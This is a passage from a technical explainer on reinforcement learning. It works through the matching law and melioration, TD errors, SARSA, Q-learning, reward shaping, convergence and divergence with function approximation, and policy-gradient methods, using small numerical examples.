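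The learner can instead update on a prediction error by subtracting its average reward from each new reward. Once A has raised the average above 0.5, B's reward of 0.5 gives a negative prediction error, so choosing B makes the learner less likely to choose it again. The expected drift stays the same, but the learner is less likely to settle on an option just because it chose that option repeatedly early on.

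Cross's rule predicts the direction of learning correctly, but the pace it predicts doesn't fit the data well. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* notes that people and animals learn more slowly as one option comes to dominate, so they keep sampling the other for longer than they would with a constant learning rate. It proposes a rate that shrinks with p(1 − p). It also cites an objection that animals sometimes adjust to changed rewards faster than replicator-like learning would.

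### The matching law

On average, a learner using Cross's rule stops changing when both options give the same reward per choice, or when it has stopped choosing one of them. Psychologists had found this pattern in animals before anyone derived it from a learning rule.

Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, gave three hungry pigeons two keys to peck. Each key had a variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay and stays available until the animal responds. He changed how the rewards were split between the keys while keeping the combined rate at one every 1.5 minutes. Each key's share of the pecks stayed within about 8 percentage points of its share of the rewards.

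The close fit depended on a penalty for switching. Pecks could not earn food during the first 1.5 seconds after a pigeon changed keys. Without the penalty, two pigeons that could get about 66% of their rewards from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks.

Herrnstein's matching law is

choices of A / choices of B = total reward from A / total reward from B

Rearranging the matching law gives the same reward per choice for both options, which is the point where Cross's rule settles. According to *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021), researchers have since reported matching in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues also reported it in fruit flies in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (2023). Most of these studies find some "undermatching", in which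 the animal chooses the better option a little less often than the law predicts.

Probability matching is different from the matching law, despite the similar name. If A gives a reward on 75% of trials and B on 25%, a probability matcher chooses A 75% of the time. It then gets 90% of its rewards from A, so it violates the matching law. When the chances of reward are fixed like this, a learner can satisfy the law only by choosing the same option every time, and it gets the most reward on average if that option is A.

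Matching does well on variable-interval schedules too. A reward that has become available on the poorer key stays there, so an occasional visit is worthwhile. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* (2015) describes matching as optimal or nearly optimal in such tasks.

It can do badly when the learner's choices affect later rewards in other ways. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, used a task in which the chance of reward depends on the present choice and the one before:

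| | Previous choice was A | Previous choice was B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A now | 0 | 1 |
| Choose B now | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose the learner chooses A with probability p, regardless of its last choice. A then gives an average reward of 1 − p, and B gives 0.4 − 0.2p. Both give 0.25 when p = 0.75. The learner's overall average reward is highest at p = 0.25, where it is 0.45. At that point A gives 0.75 and B only 0.35, so a matching learner shifts towards A, which lowers A's average reward. Alternating between A and B would give an average of 0.6, but a learner that ignores its last choice can't alternate.

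According to *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004), matching equalises the average reward per choice across options, while maximising equalises the extra reward from choosing each option slightly more often.

### Why so many learning rules lead to matching

Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, explained matching by a property that many learning rules share. Two quantities have a positive covariance if they tend to be above their averages at the same time. A covariance rule changes the strength of a connection between neurons, w, by multiplying reward by neural activity after subtracting the average from at least one of them:

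change in w = α × reward × (activity − average activity)

or

change in w = α × (reward − average reward) × activity

On average, both rules change w by α times the covariance of reward and activity. The first rule uses the raw reward, and the second uses a prediction error, which is the reward minus the average reward. Cross's rule is of the first kind, with p as the learned quantity. Activity is 1 when the learner chooses A and 0 when it chooses B, so its average is p.

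The proof is short for two options. If reward depends on a neuron's activity only through the choice the animal makes, the covariance equals

p(1 − p) × (A's average reward − B's average reward) × (average activity when choosing A − average activity when choosing B)

Once learning has settled, the covariance must be zero, because otherwise w would keep drifting. If the animal still chooses both options, and the neuron's average activity differs between them, the two average rewards must be equal, which is the matching law. This result doesn't depend on how the network is wired.

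The argument also assumes that learning is slow enough for w to follow its average drift, and that the rule relates each reward only to activity on the same trial. The second assumption makes the learner short-sighted. Loewenstein and Seung also showed that a rule driven by the sum of the covariances between reward and all past activity leads to maximising instead.

Real synapses are unlikely to subtract an average perfectly. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, found that leaving 10% of the average in place made a simulated synapse grow steadily, much as a cue's strength does under direct reinforcement. Letting the synapse decay gradually stopped the growth, and the learner then undermatched slightly, as animals do. With a hard ceiling on strength instead, both synapses would reach it and the learner would choose at random.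 Loewenstein cautions that undermatching doesn't prove that animals use a covariance rule, since other models predict it too.

We therefore can't tell from matching whether the brain learns from raw reward or from an error, because both versions of the covariance rule lead to matching.

### Prediction errors that still lead to matching

Sakai and Fukai proved a more general result that doesn't depend on covariance. When a learner chooses A with probability p, its average reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. If r₁ and r₂ themselves depend on p, the average reward changes with p at the rate

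(r₁ − r₂) + p × (change in r₁) + (1 − p) × (change in r₂)

where the changes are per unit of p. At the best p, the whole expression is zero. In their task this happens at 0.25, where A's advantage of 0.4 exactly cancels the damage that choosing more A does to the two average rewards. A learner that treats r₁ and r₂ as fixed leaves out the last two terms. It stops only when r₁ = r₂, so it matches.

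Actor–critic learners also match, even though a prediction error trains their policy. In Sakai and Fukai's simplest actor–critic, the critic keeps a running average of reward, and the policy learns from the difference between each reward and that average. In simulations, this learner matched, and so did one with no critic. Another of their papers, *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008), found that an actor–critic settles on matching even where it isn't the best policy, though matching earned about as much as the best policy in many practical situations.

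Sakai and Fukai also simulated an error-driven learner that did not match. It used a form of Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action separately and favours the action with the higher estimate. When this preference was very strong, the learner ended up choosing only B, which earns 0.4. That is better than the 0.25 earned by matching, although this learner, like the others, took only the immediate reward into account.

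A learner can do much better in this task if it remembers its last choice. After B, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and choosing B gives 0.4. After A, choosing B gives 0.2 and choosing A gives nothing. So even a learner that maximises only the next reward will alternate between A and B, and will average 0.6 per choice. In MDP terms, the state should include the last choice, which the learners that matched had left out.

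Sakai and Fukai proved that when the state contains all the relevant information, a learner using the matching strategy also maximises reward, unless it gets stuck at a local optimum. In a harder task, where the reward depended on the last two choices as well as the present one, only an actor–critic that remembered both earlier choices reached the best possible average reward. Memory alone is not always enough to maximise reward, and these actor–critics also estimated the value of each state with a TD error, so their target included later rewards as well as immediate ones.

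### When the better-looking option is worse

Suppose x is the share of the last ten choices that went to A. Choosing A pays 6 − 4x and choosing B pays 4 − 4x:

| Share of recent choices given to A | A pays | B pays | Average reward if the share stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A always pays 2 more than B, yet the more often the learner chooses A, the less it earns. If it learns from errors in predicting immediate reward, its predictions follow the current payoffs, and it chooses A more and more often. It ends up always choosing A (x = 1) and earning 2 per choice. Its prediction errors are then zero, but it earns half of what it would get by always choosing B. Trying B once wouldn't help, because B pays nothing by then.

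Cross's rule also moves the learner towards choosing A. With the payoffs divided by 6 to bring them between 0 and 1, the drift is αp(1 − p)/3, which always favours A. Remembering the last ten choices doesn't help a learner that considers only the next reward, because A gives the larger next reward whatever those choices were.

Psychologists call this melioration, shifting towards whichever option currently gives more reward. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, describe a 1986 experiment with almost the same structure. People earned two cents for each press of one of two keys, and had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The wait after pressing key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew with the share of the last ten presses that had gone to key 1. The best strategy was to press only key 2,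 and pressing only key 1 would earn 67% as much. None of the 17 participants found the best strategy, all but one pressed key 1 more often, and over 40% pressed it at least nine times in ten.

Those participants had only 100 practice choices and nobody had told them how the waits worked, so some may not have noticed the pattern. In later experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues told people how to maximise their earnings, but this only partly reduced melioration. People were also more likely to miss the best strategy when the effect of a choice was spread over a longer run of later choices.

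Rats and pigeons typically lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards in comparable tasks, though pigeons' choices in one study fell between melioration and maximising. The evidence for short-sighted choice is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't favour either reinforcement signal, because raw reward and immediate-reward errors both lead to melioration.

Neither signal includes a choice's effect on later payoffs. Choosing A instead of B brings 2 more now, but it lowers each of the next ten payoffs by 0.4, a total loss of 4. A learner using raw reward can account for that loss if it applies each reward to a fading record of its recent choices, called an eligibility trace. Seung explains that a long trace moves a learner from matching towards maximising but makes learning noisier.

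A learner that uses prediction errors can also account for the loss if the target includes later rewards, the learner keeps track of its last ten choices, and the discount factor is high enough. With a discount factor of 0.8, the ten later losses add up to only about 1.4, so A still has the higher value. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to about 2.3, and the learner should choose B.

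## How does a prediction error come to cover long-term reward?

A high discount factor only helps a learner that can predict later rewards. A task with two states shows how a learner can learn to do this from prediction errors. In state S, the learner can "take", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run through the task), or "wait", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state T. T has a single action, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 1 for taking and 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for waiting, so the learner should wait.

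Suppose the learner keeps a strength for each action, starting at 0, and changes it using only the reward that comes with that action. At a learning rate of 0.5, after three tries, "take" has a strength of 1.5 under direct reinforcement and 0.875 under the immediate-reward error. "Wait" stays at 0 under both rules, because it brings no reward and the learner predicts none. The reward of 3 strengthens the action in T, but without an eligibility trace neither rule passes any of it back to S, so both learners end up choosing "take".

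### The Bellman equation

The way out starts from the definition of the return. Every reward after the first carries at least one factor of γ, so we can take that factor outside a bracket:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The bracket is the return from the next state onwards. Now average both sides over everything that could happen from state s. The left side becomes V(s). In an MDP, what happens after the next state, s′, depends only on s′ and the policy, so the bracket averages to V(s′). This gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

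V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)]

For a particular action, it becomes

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

where Σ adds up the possible next states. The value of a finished episode is 0. If the learner follows the best policy, V(s′) is the Q-value of the best action in s′. In the take-or-wait task, V(T) is 3, so Q(wait) is 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Only one set of predictions can satisfy the equation for a given policy, so the equation isn't circular, although it defines each value from other values and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, admit that this "might look circular". To see why, suppose two sets of predictions both satisfied it, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. The rewards are the same for both sets, so the gap in any state is γ times an average of the gaps in the states that follow, which is at most γd. Therefore d is at most γd, and since γ is below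 1, d must be 0.

This partly answers Lochner and colleagues' worry about the missing ground truth. When the learner waits, it doesn't observe the figure of 2.7 directly. But only one set of values fits the task's rewards and transitions, so the learner can look for its mistakes by checking whether its predictions are consistent with each other.

### From the equation to an error

Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, derives the TD error from this check. The two sides of the Bellman equation agree only when the values are correct, so a gap between them shows that some prediction is wrong. Calculating the gap exactly would take knowledge of every transition probability, which an animal in a new place doesn't have. It can use the reward and the next state it actually meets as a sample:

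δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

change in V(s) = αδ

The samples are noisy but right on average, and a small learning rate averages out the noise. The target, r + γV(s′), combines the observed reward, r, with an estimate of later reward, γV(s′). In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) called this use of earlier estimates to learn new ones "bootstrapping".

If γ is 0, the guess drops out and the TD error becomes r − V(s), the immediate-reward error. If the learner also predicts by summing the strengths of all the cues present, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, applied at every moment instead of once per trial. With γ at 0, the take-or-wait learner takes. Waiting is better when 3γ is greater than 1, which means any γ above one third.

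The prediction error covers long-term reward because of the added term, γV(s′), so fading can replace the subtraction here, as it did for a single cue in conditioning. Suppose a learner's reinforcement signal is r + γV(s′), with no prediction subtracted, and its strength w for the present state fades by αw at each visit. The total change in w is α(r + γV(s′)) − αw, which equals αδ. This learner would learn long-term values without any neuron having to signal an error. But it wouldn't be an example of direct reinforcement, because its signal includes a prediction as well as the reward.

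### SARSA and Q-learning

Knowing that T is worth 3 doesn't help a learner in S unless it also knows that waiting leads to T. Learning a value for each action removes the need for that knowledge. There are two common ways to do it, and they differ in the guess they use for the next state:

SARSA: δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q-learning: δ = r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

In SARSA, a′ is the action the learner chooses next. The name stands for the items used in one update: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if the learner then takes a different one.

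T has only one action, so the two methods give the same numbers in the take-or-wait task. Suppose the learner tries both "take" and "wait" on each pass, with a learning rate of 0.5:

| After pass | Q(take) | Q(wait) | Q of the action in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.35 | 2.625 |
| Limit | 1 | 2.7 | 3 |

On the first pass, waiting leads to state T, whose predicted value is still 0, so Q(wait) doesn't change. The reward of 3 then raises the prediction in T to 1.5. On the second pass, the target for waiting is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and Q(wait) moves halfway to it. On the third pass, the target is 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025, and Q(wait) overtakes Q(take).

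Waiting never brought any reward in S. The learner came to prefer it because the reward had first raised the prediction in T. In a longer chain of states, each pass would extend the reward's effect on predictions back by one more step, which can be very slow. An eligibility trace speeds this up by letting each error change several earlier predictions at once.

SARSA and Q-learning give different values if T has a second action, "drop", which gives no reward and ends the episode. Suppose the learner is clumsy, or still exploring, and drops 70% of the time. Under SARSA, T is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, so Q(wait) settles around 0.81 and the learner prefers to take. Q-learning uses only the value of the best action in T, so it still puts Q(wait) at 2.7. SARSA's value is correct if the learner will keep dropping, but Q-learning's is correct if it will stop. SARSA is called "on-policy"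 because it learns the values of the policy the learner follows, while Q-learning is "off-policy".

### Why learn from a guess?

A TD learner corrects each prediction using the next one, before the real outcome is known. Sutton's main example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD learner raises its prediction for days like Monday straight away. A learner that compares each forecast with the outcome has to wait until Saturday and remember the whole week.

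Bootstrapping can also make better use of the same experience. Sutton describes a bad position in a board game, one that has led to a loss in 90% of past games. A player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one, and then happens to win. A player who learned only from the outcome would rate the new position as a win, but a TD learner would rate it about as bad as the position that followed, which is much more sensible.

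Sutton proved a general version of this for a learner trained repeatedly on a fixed set of recorded sequences. Under certain conditions, the simplest TD method arrives at the values that would be correct for the Markov process most likely to have produced the data. Learning from final outcomes fits the recorded outcomes more closely but misses what the sequences have in common. TD's advantage depends on the state containing everything that matters. If the bad position had been much less bad when reached from the new one, the lucky win would have been real evidence, and the TD learner would have discounted it.

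Sutton points out that TD methods cannot be distinguished from ordinary error correction when an outcome immediately follows each prediction. This is another reason why simple conditioning trials reveal so little about which method an animal uses.

### What the errors add up to

So far the TD error has trained predictions. It can also serve as the reward for a policy, and it is not obvious that a learner that pursues TD errors will get the most reward. Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the next one, and so on. Write out the errors along one episode, each discounted by its delay:

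δ₀ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)

When we add these lines, the γV(s₁) in the first cancels the −γV(s₁) in the second, the γ²V(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on down. The last prediction is 0 because the episode is over. Only the rewards and the first prediction survive:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = G − V(s₀)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives this result for episodes of any length. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that if the learner stops early, the prediction for the last state it reached stays in the sum in place of the missing rewards. The terms cancel exactly only if the predictions stay fixed while the learner adds up the errors.

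The predictions need not be accurate, though. Suppose the learner predicts a value of 0.5 for S and 2 for T. If it waits, the errors are 0 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and 3 − 2 = 1, and their discounted sum is 1.3 + 0.9 = 2.2. If it takes, the only error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sums differ by 1.7, as do the returns of 2.7 and 1. Each sum is the return minus the starting prediction of 0.5, so a learner that maximises the discounted sum of its TD errors also maximises its return, whatever it predicts.

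Immediate-reward errors don't have this property. Suppose a learner predicts the next reward in each state and has learned to expect 3 in T. The error in T is then 0. If the learner waits in S, its errors sum to 0 minus its prediction for S. If it takes, they sum to 1 minus the same prediction. Maximising this sum leads it to take, because its prediction in T cancels the later reward. A TD learner also subtracts its prediction for T, but it has already included the discounted prediction in the error for the action that led there.

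### When one step ahead is enough

Work on reward shaping explains why a learner may not need to add up the errors from a whole episode. In reward shaping, an engineer adds extra rewards to a task to speed up learning, but the learner may pursue them at the expense of the task. For example, a bonus of 2 for taking would make taking worth 3, and the learner would be right to stop waiting.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe way of doing it in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for a finished episode, and replace the reward with

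shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As Schulman and colleagues explain, the potentials cancel in the same way as the predictions did, so the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀). The learner's choices cannot change its starting state, s₀, so the best policy stays the same. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace results of this kind back to Evan Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, though according to the notes their proof needs an extra assumption about the transitions.

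If the potential is the learner's own prediction, V, the shaped reward equals the TD error. Schulman and colleagues note that if these predictions are the true values under the best policy, every state in the shaped task has a value of 0. This is because shaping subtracts the potential from each state's value, and here the two are equal. The shaped value of an action is the expected next shaped reward plus γ times the shaped value of the next state, which is 0. The best action is therefore the one with the highest expected TD error on the next step.

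In the take-or-wait task, the right predictions are 2.7 for S and 3 for T:

take: 1 + 0 − 2.7 = −1.7

wait: 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0

A learner that maximises only its next TD error will wait. The best action never has a positive expected error, because the learner's value estimate already assumes it will take that action, and every worse action has a negative expected error.

The short-sighted choice works only because V already includes the later rewards. If the learner wrongly believed that T was worth nothing, the errors would be 1 − V(S) for taking and 0 − V(S) for waiting, and it would take. Schulman and colleagues proposed a method that can use one error, the whole sum, or something in between. It discounts later errors by an extra factor, λ, between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the learner uses only the next error, which is less noisy but can mislead it if V is wrong. When λ is 1, it uses all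 the errors, which is noisier but doesn't mislead it when V is wrong.

Real learners have to improve their policy before their values are right. In an actor–critic, the critic's TD error trains the policy. The policy-learning part never receives the external reward directly, and Niv describes the TD error as a surrogate for it. Suppose the learner still chooses taking half the time, and the critic has the correct values for that policy. S is then worth (1 + 2.7)/2 = 1.85, so taking produces an error of −0.85 and waiting an error of +0.85. The learner therefore becomes less likely to take and more likely to wait, even though it gets a reward for taking and nothing for waiting. Direct reinforcement without a trace would make it more likely to take.

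Another difficulty in shaping with V is that V changes as the learner learns. According to *Reward Shaping*, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. The cancellation still works as long as the amount credited for entering a state matches the amount later subtracted for leaving it. An ordinary TD learner may update its prediction between entering and leaving, so the amounts match only approximately, but the difference is slight when the learning rate is small.

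### Second-order conditioning

Conditioning experiments can test whether animals use the extra term, even though the animals have no choices to make. In a second-order experiment, the experimenter plays a tone before giving food until the animal responds to the tone. The experimenter then shows a light before the tone and gives no food. Animals start responding to the light, although food has never followed it. Niv's everyday example is money, which people value because of what it leads to.

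Under direct reinforcement, the animal learns nothing about the light, since those trials have no reward. The Rescorla–Wagner model does worse because it treats the light and tone as parts of one trial. The animal predicts 0 + 1 = 1 and gets nothing, so the error is −1 and the light becomes an inhibitor.

The TD rule gives the right answer. Suppose the light goes off just as the tone comes on, the learning rate is 0.2 and γ is 0.9. When the tone comes on, the error for the light is

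δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

so the light's strength rises to 0.18 on the first trial. The tone acts as a reward because the animal has learned to predict food from it. Meanwhile the tone is losing strength, since no food follows it. By the fourth trial the light has reached 0.37 and the tone has fallen to 0.41. After the fifth trial the light weakens too. The TD rule therefore predicts second-order responding that grows and then fades, unless the experimenter keeps reminding the animal that food follows the tone.

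If the light and tone instead came on and went off together, without food, the TD error for both would be 0 − 1 = −1, and the light would become an inhibitor. The same rule can therefore produce either second-order conditioning or conditioned inhibition, depending on the timing of the cues. The Rescorla–Wagner model does not represent time within a trial, so it cannot distinguish the two arrangements. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, attribute the model's failure to explain higher-order conditioning to the same limitation.

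Second-order conditioning is good evidence against any rule that learns only from the immediate reward, but weaker evidence for TD learning in particular. An animal might learn that the tone follows the light and that food follows the tone, then combine the two when it sees the light. It would then expect food without having used one prediction to train another.

### When the predictions come right

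According to Sutton, nobody before 1988 had proved that any TD method was stable or reached the correct predictions. He proved this for the simplest one, TD(0), which changes only the latest prediction at each step. His theorem applies when the learner observes a process without influencing it, every episode eventually ends, the learning rate is small enough, and the cues let the learner set each state's prediction independently of the others. The predictions then converge "in expected value", meaning that the average over many such learners approaches the correct predictions, while each learner's predictions keep fluctuating.

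Watkins and Dayan proved a stronger result for Q-learning, which covers choice as well. The Q-values converge to those of the best policy with probability 1, on these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The learner stores a separate number for every action in every state.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each action, its learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

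Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. They shrink slowly enough for the learner to recover from any bad starting point, and fast enough for the noise to average out. A constant rate such as 0.5 does not meet the condition, but this does no harm in the take-or-wait task because nothing there is random.

Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the learner's experience into a card game. Each card records one step: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The cards are stacked with the latest on top. To take an action, the player searches down the stack for cards that match the current state and that action. At each match, the player tosses a coin weighted by the learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the older cards below. On tails, the search continues. Watkins and Dayan showed that the learner's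 current Q-values, although bootstrapped from other predictions, are exactly the best achievable values in this game. As the stack grows, the game's odds and average rewards approach those of the real task, so the Q-values approach the correct ones.

The condition about trying everything is easy to break. Suppose a learner in the take-or-wait task always chooses the action with the higher Q-value, and happens to take first. Q(take) rises to 0.5 while Q(wait) stays at 0, so the learner never waits. It behaves like a short-sighted learner even though its error signal and discount factor are right.

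SARSA also needs the right kind of exploration. Singh et al. explain that a convergence proof for an on-policy method has to specify more about how the learner explores, because the updates depend on the actions it chooses. For example, the learner that dropped 70% of the time has to gradually stop dropping for SARSA to find the best policy.

### When the predictions blow up

An animal that never sees exactly the same scene twice cannot keep a separate number for every action in every state, and neither can a program playing a complicated game. They have to share weights between states, as the Rescorla–Wagner model does when it adds up cues. Engineers call this function approximation, and the guarantee for Q-learning does not extend to it.

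*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and there is never any reward, so both states have a value of 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The learner has a single weight, w, and predicts a value of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Setting w to 0 would make both predictions perfect.

If w starts at 1 and the learner updates from state 1, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, so w increases. This raises the prediction for state 2 twice as much as the prediction for state 1, so the next error is bigger. At a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred such updates bring w to more than 11,000, and all of this value comes from the learner's own predictions.

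Updates from state 2 pull w back down, but only weakly, since the error there is 0.99 × 2w − 2w = −0.02w. A learner that follows the process is in state 2 almost all the time, so w shrinks to 0. But if more than about 4% of the updates come from state 1, w grows on average. At γ = 0, w would shrink in either case, so the instability comes from the term that brings in later rewards.

Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) is the classic source for this kind of failure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes his example as a star, with five outer states that all lead to one inner state. The learner updates all six states equally often, although the policy it is evaluating would soon reach the inner state, and the learner's weights grow without limit. The example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto later called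 the "deadly triad".

The survey adds that any two of the three can be combined safely, and uses this to explain the success of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which bootstrapped and used function approximation but learned on-policy, from games against itself. This rule does not always hold. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that on-policy learning can also diverge, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy constructed such a case in 1997, using predictions that were not a weighted sum of cues. For predictions that are weighted sums, Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights in SARSA, and in the method behind TD-Gammon, may oscillate for ever but cannot grow without limit.

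### How far the cures go

Baird also proposed a remedy. Ordinary error correction is gradient descent on a squared error with a fixed target. In TD learning, the target changes whenever the weights do, but the update does not account for this. Baird's residual-gradient method does, so it performs gradient descent on the squared TD error. In the two-state example, the TD error is 0.98w, so the method can reduce it only by shrinking w. The method always converges, but according to the survey, it may converge to different predictions from the ones TD learning is meant to reach.

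Gradient TD methods also deal with the triad. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) mentions their main drawback, which is that the learner has to adjust a second set of quantities on a different timescale. An actor–critic built on them would have three sets of quantities changing together, and the paper leaves analysing such a learner to future work.

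Practitioners mostly used these methods without guarantees. The deep Q-network combines Q-learning with a neural network, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it contains the whole triad, because the network approximates the values, the targets are bootstrapped, and the learner replays old experience that may not match its present policy. One of its safeguards is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the weights that the learner uses to calculate its targets, so an update doesn't immediately raise its own target. In the two-state example, this would slow the growth of w but not stop it, because the copy eventually catches up.

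*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of Q-learning that estimates values as weighted sums of cues. This version adds a target network and truncation, which cuts off extreme values. The stability guarantee holds only up to an error that depends on how well the cues can represent the true values. The paper still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood.

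The original algorithm may not need repairs. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that Q-learning with weighted sums keeps its weights bounded if the learner usually picks actions with high Q-values, gives every action some chance, and adjusts how strongly it favours high-valued actions as the weights grow. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows how fast the weights come within bounds. These results are consistent with Baird's because the learners gather experience differently. Baird's learner updated all the states equally often whatever its current values were, whereas Meyn's follows a policy close to the one its current Q-values rank best, which makes its learning nearly on-policy.

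These results concern only stability, and a learner needs more than that. Liu and colleagues stress that the weights reach only a bounded region, whereas the same kind of learner reaches the correct values when it uses a table. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) describes a similar problem with several modified versions that do converge, which can settle on biased values with no good guarantee of performance. In the take-or-wait task, a learner that had settled on 2 for taking and 1 for waiting would be stable, but it would take every time.

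## Can a learner given only raw reward optimise the long term?

These problems all involve bootstrapping, which a learner can do without. After an episode of the take-or-wait task ends, a learner that waited can add up its discounted rewards to get the return of 2.7.

Lochner and colleagues hold that direct reinforcement cannot teach an MDP because nothing provides a ground truth for the prediction of long-term reward. Nothing does at the moment when the learner waits, but one step later the learner has a sample of the long-term reward, made up entirely of rewards it has received.

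### Learning values from complete episodes

Engineers call learning from the returns of complete episodes Monte Carlo learning. The learner keeps a value for each action and moves it towards every return that follows:

change in Q = α(G − Q)

When Sutton introduced TD methods, he described this kind of comparison between a prediction and the actual outcome as the conventional way to learn predictions. Suppose the learner tries both actions on each pass, with a learning rate of 0.5. Q(wait) is then 1.35 after one pass, 2.03 after two and 2.36 after three, while Q(take) is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The learner prefers waiting after one pass, whereas Q-learning needed three passes.

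This rule still subtracts a prediction, but the learner doesn't need to. It could average the returns that followed each action. Or it could strengthen Q by αG and let it fade by αQ, so that Q settles at the average return, just as a single cue's strength settled at the average reward when it could fade.

### Training a policy with the return

A learner can also skip values and use the return to train its policy. Let p be the probability of waiting in S, and let it depend on a weight w through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as w rises. Let a be 1 if the learner waits and 0 if it takes. After each episode, REINFORCE makes this change:

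change in w = α × G × (a − p)

If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. Waiting then raises w by α × 2.7 × 0.5 = 1.35α, and taking lowers it by α × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5α. Each happens half the time, so the average change is +0.425α and the learner drifts towards waiting. At a learning rate of 0.1, this drift would bring p from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 80 episodes.

To see why this works in any episodic MDP, write the average return as a sum over every possible course of an episode, each with a probability P and a return G:

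average return = Σ P × G

If w rises slightly, this sum changes at the rate Σ (rate of change of P) × G. The learner cannot run every possible course to calculate that, so we multiply and divide each term by P:

Σ P × [(rate of change of P)/P] × G

This is the average, over the episodes the learner goes through, of G × (rate of change of P)/P. One episode therefore gives an estimate that is noisy but right on average. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace the method back to the late 1960s.

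P is the product of the learner's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The ratio for a product is the sum of the ratios for its factors, and the environment's factors don't depend on w, so their ratios are zero. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. For the sigmoid policy, the ratio is 1 − p for waiting and −p for taking, which is a − p in both cases.

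In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved this for networks that get one reward at the end of an episode of fixed length. With the same learning rate α for every weight, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of the expected reward, so on average the weights move in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. He also noted that the method extends to rewards at every step. The learner can add them up, or credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, which is usually less noisy.

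Williams's theorem is weaker than the convergence proof for Q-learning. It gives only the direction of the average step, and a learner that always moves toward higher expected reward can stop at a local optimum. Williams had no general proof of convergence, and his family of rules includes Cross's rule, which can get stuck on the worse option.

But learning values also has a weakness. Baxter and Bartlett point out that when a learner's values are only approximate, the policy that picks the highest-valued action can get worse after an update, even if some setting of the weights would have given the best policy. The stable learner that settled on 2 for taking and 1 for waiting has this problem. A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights to raise the reward directly, rather than to make the values accurate.

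### Using each reward as it arrives

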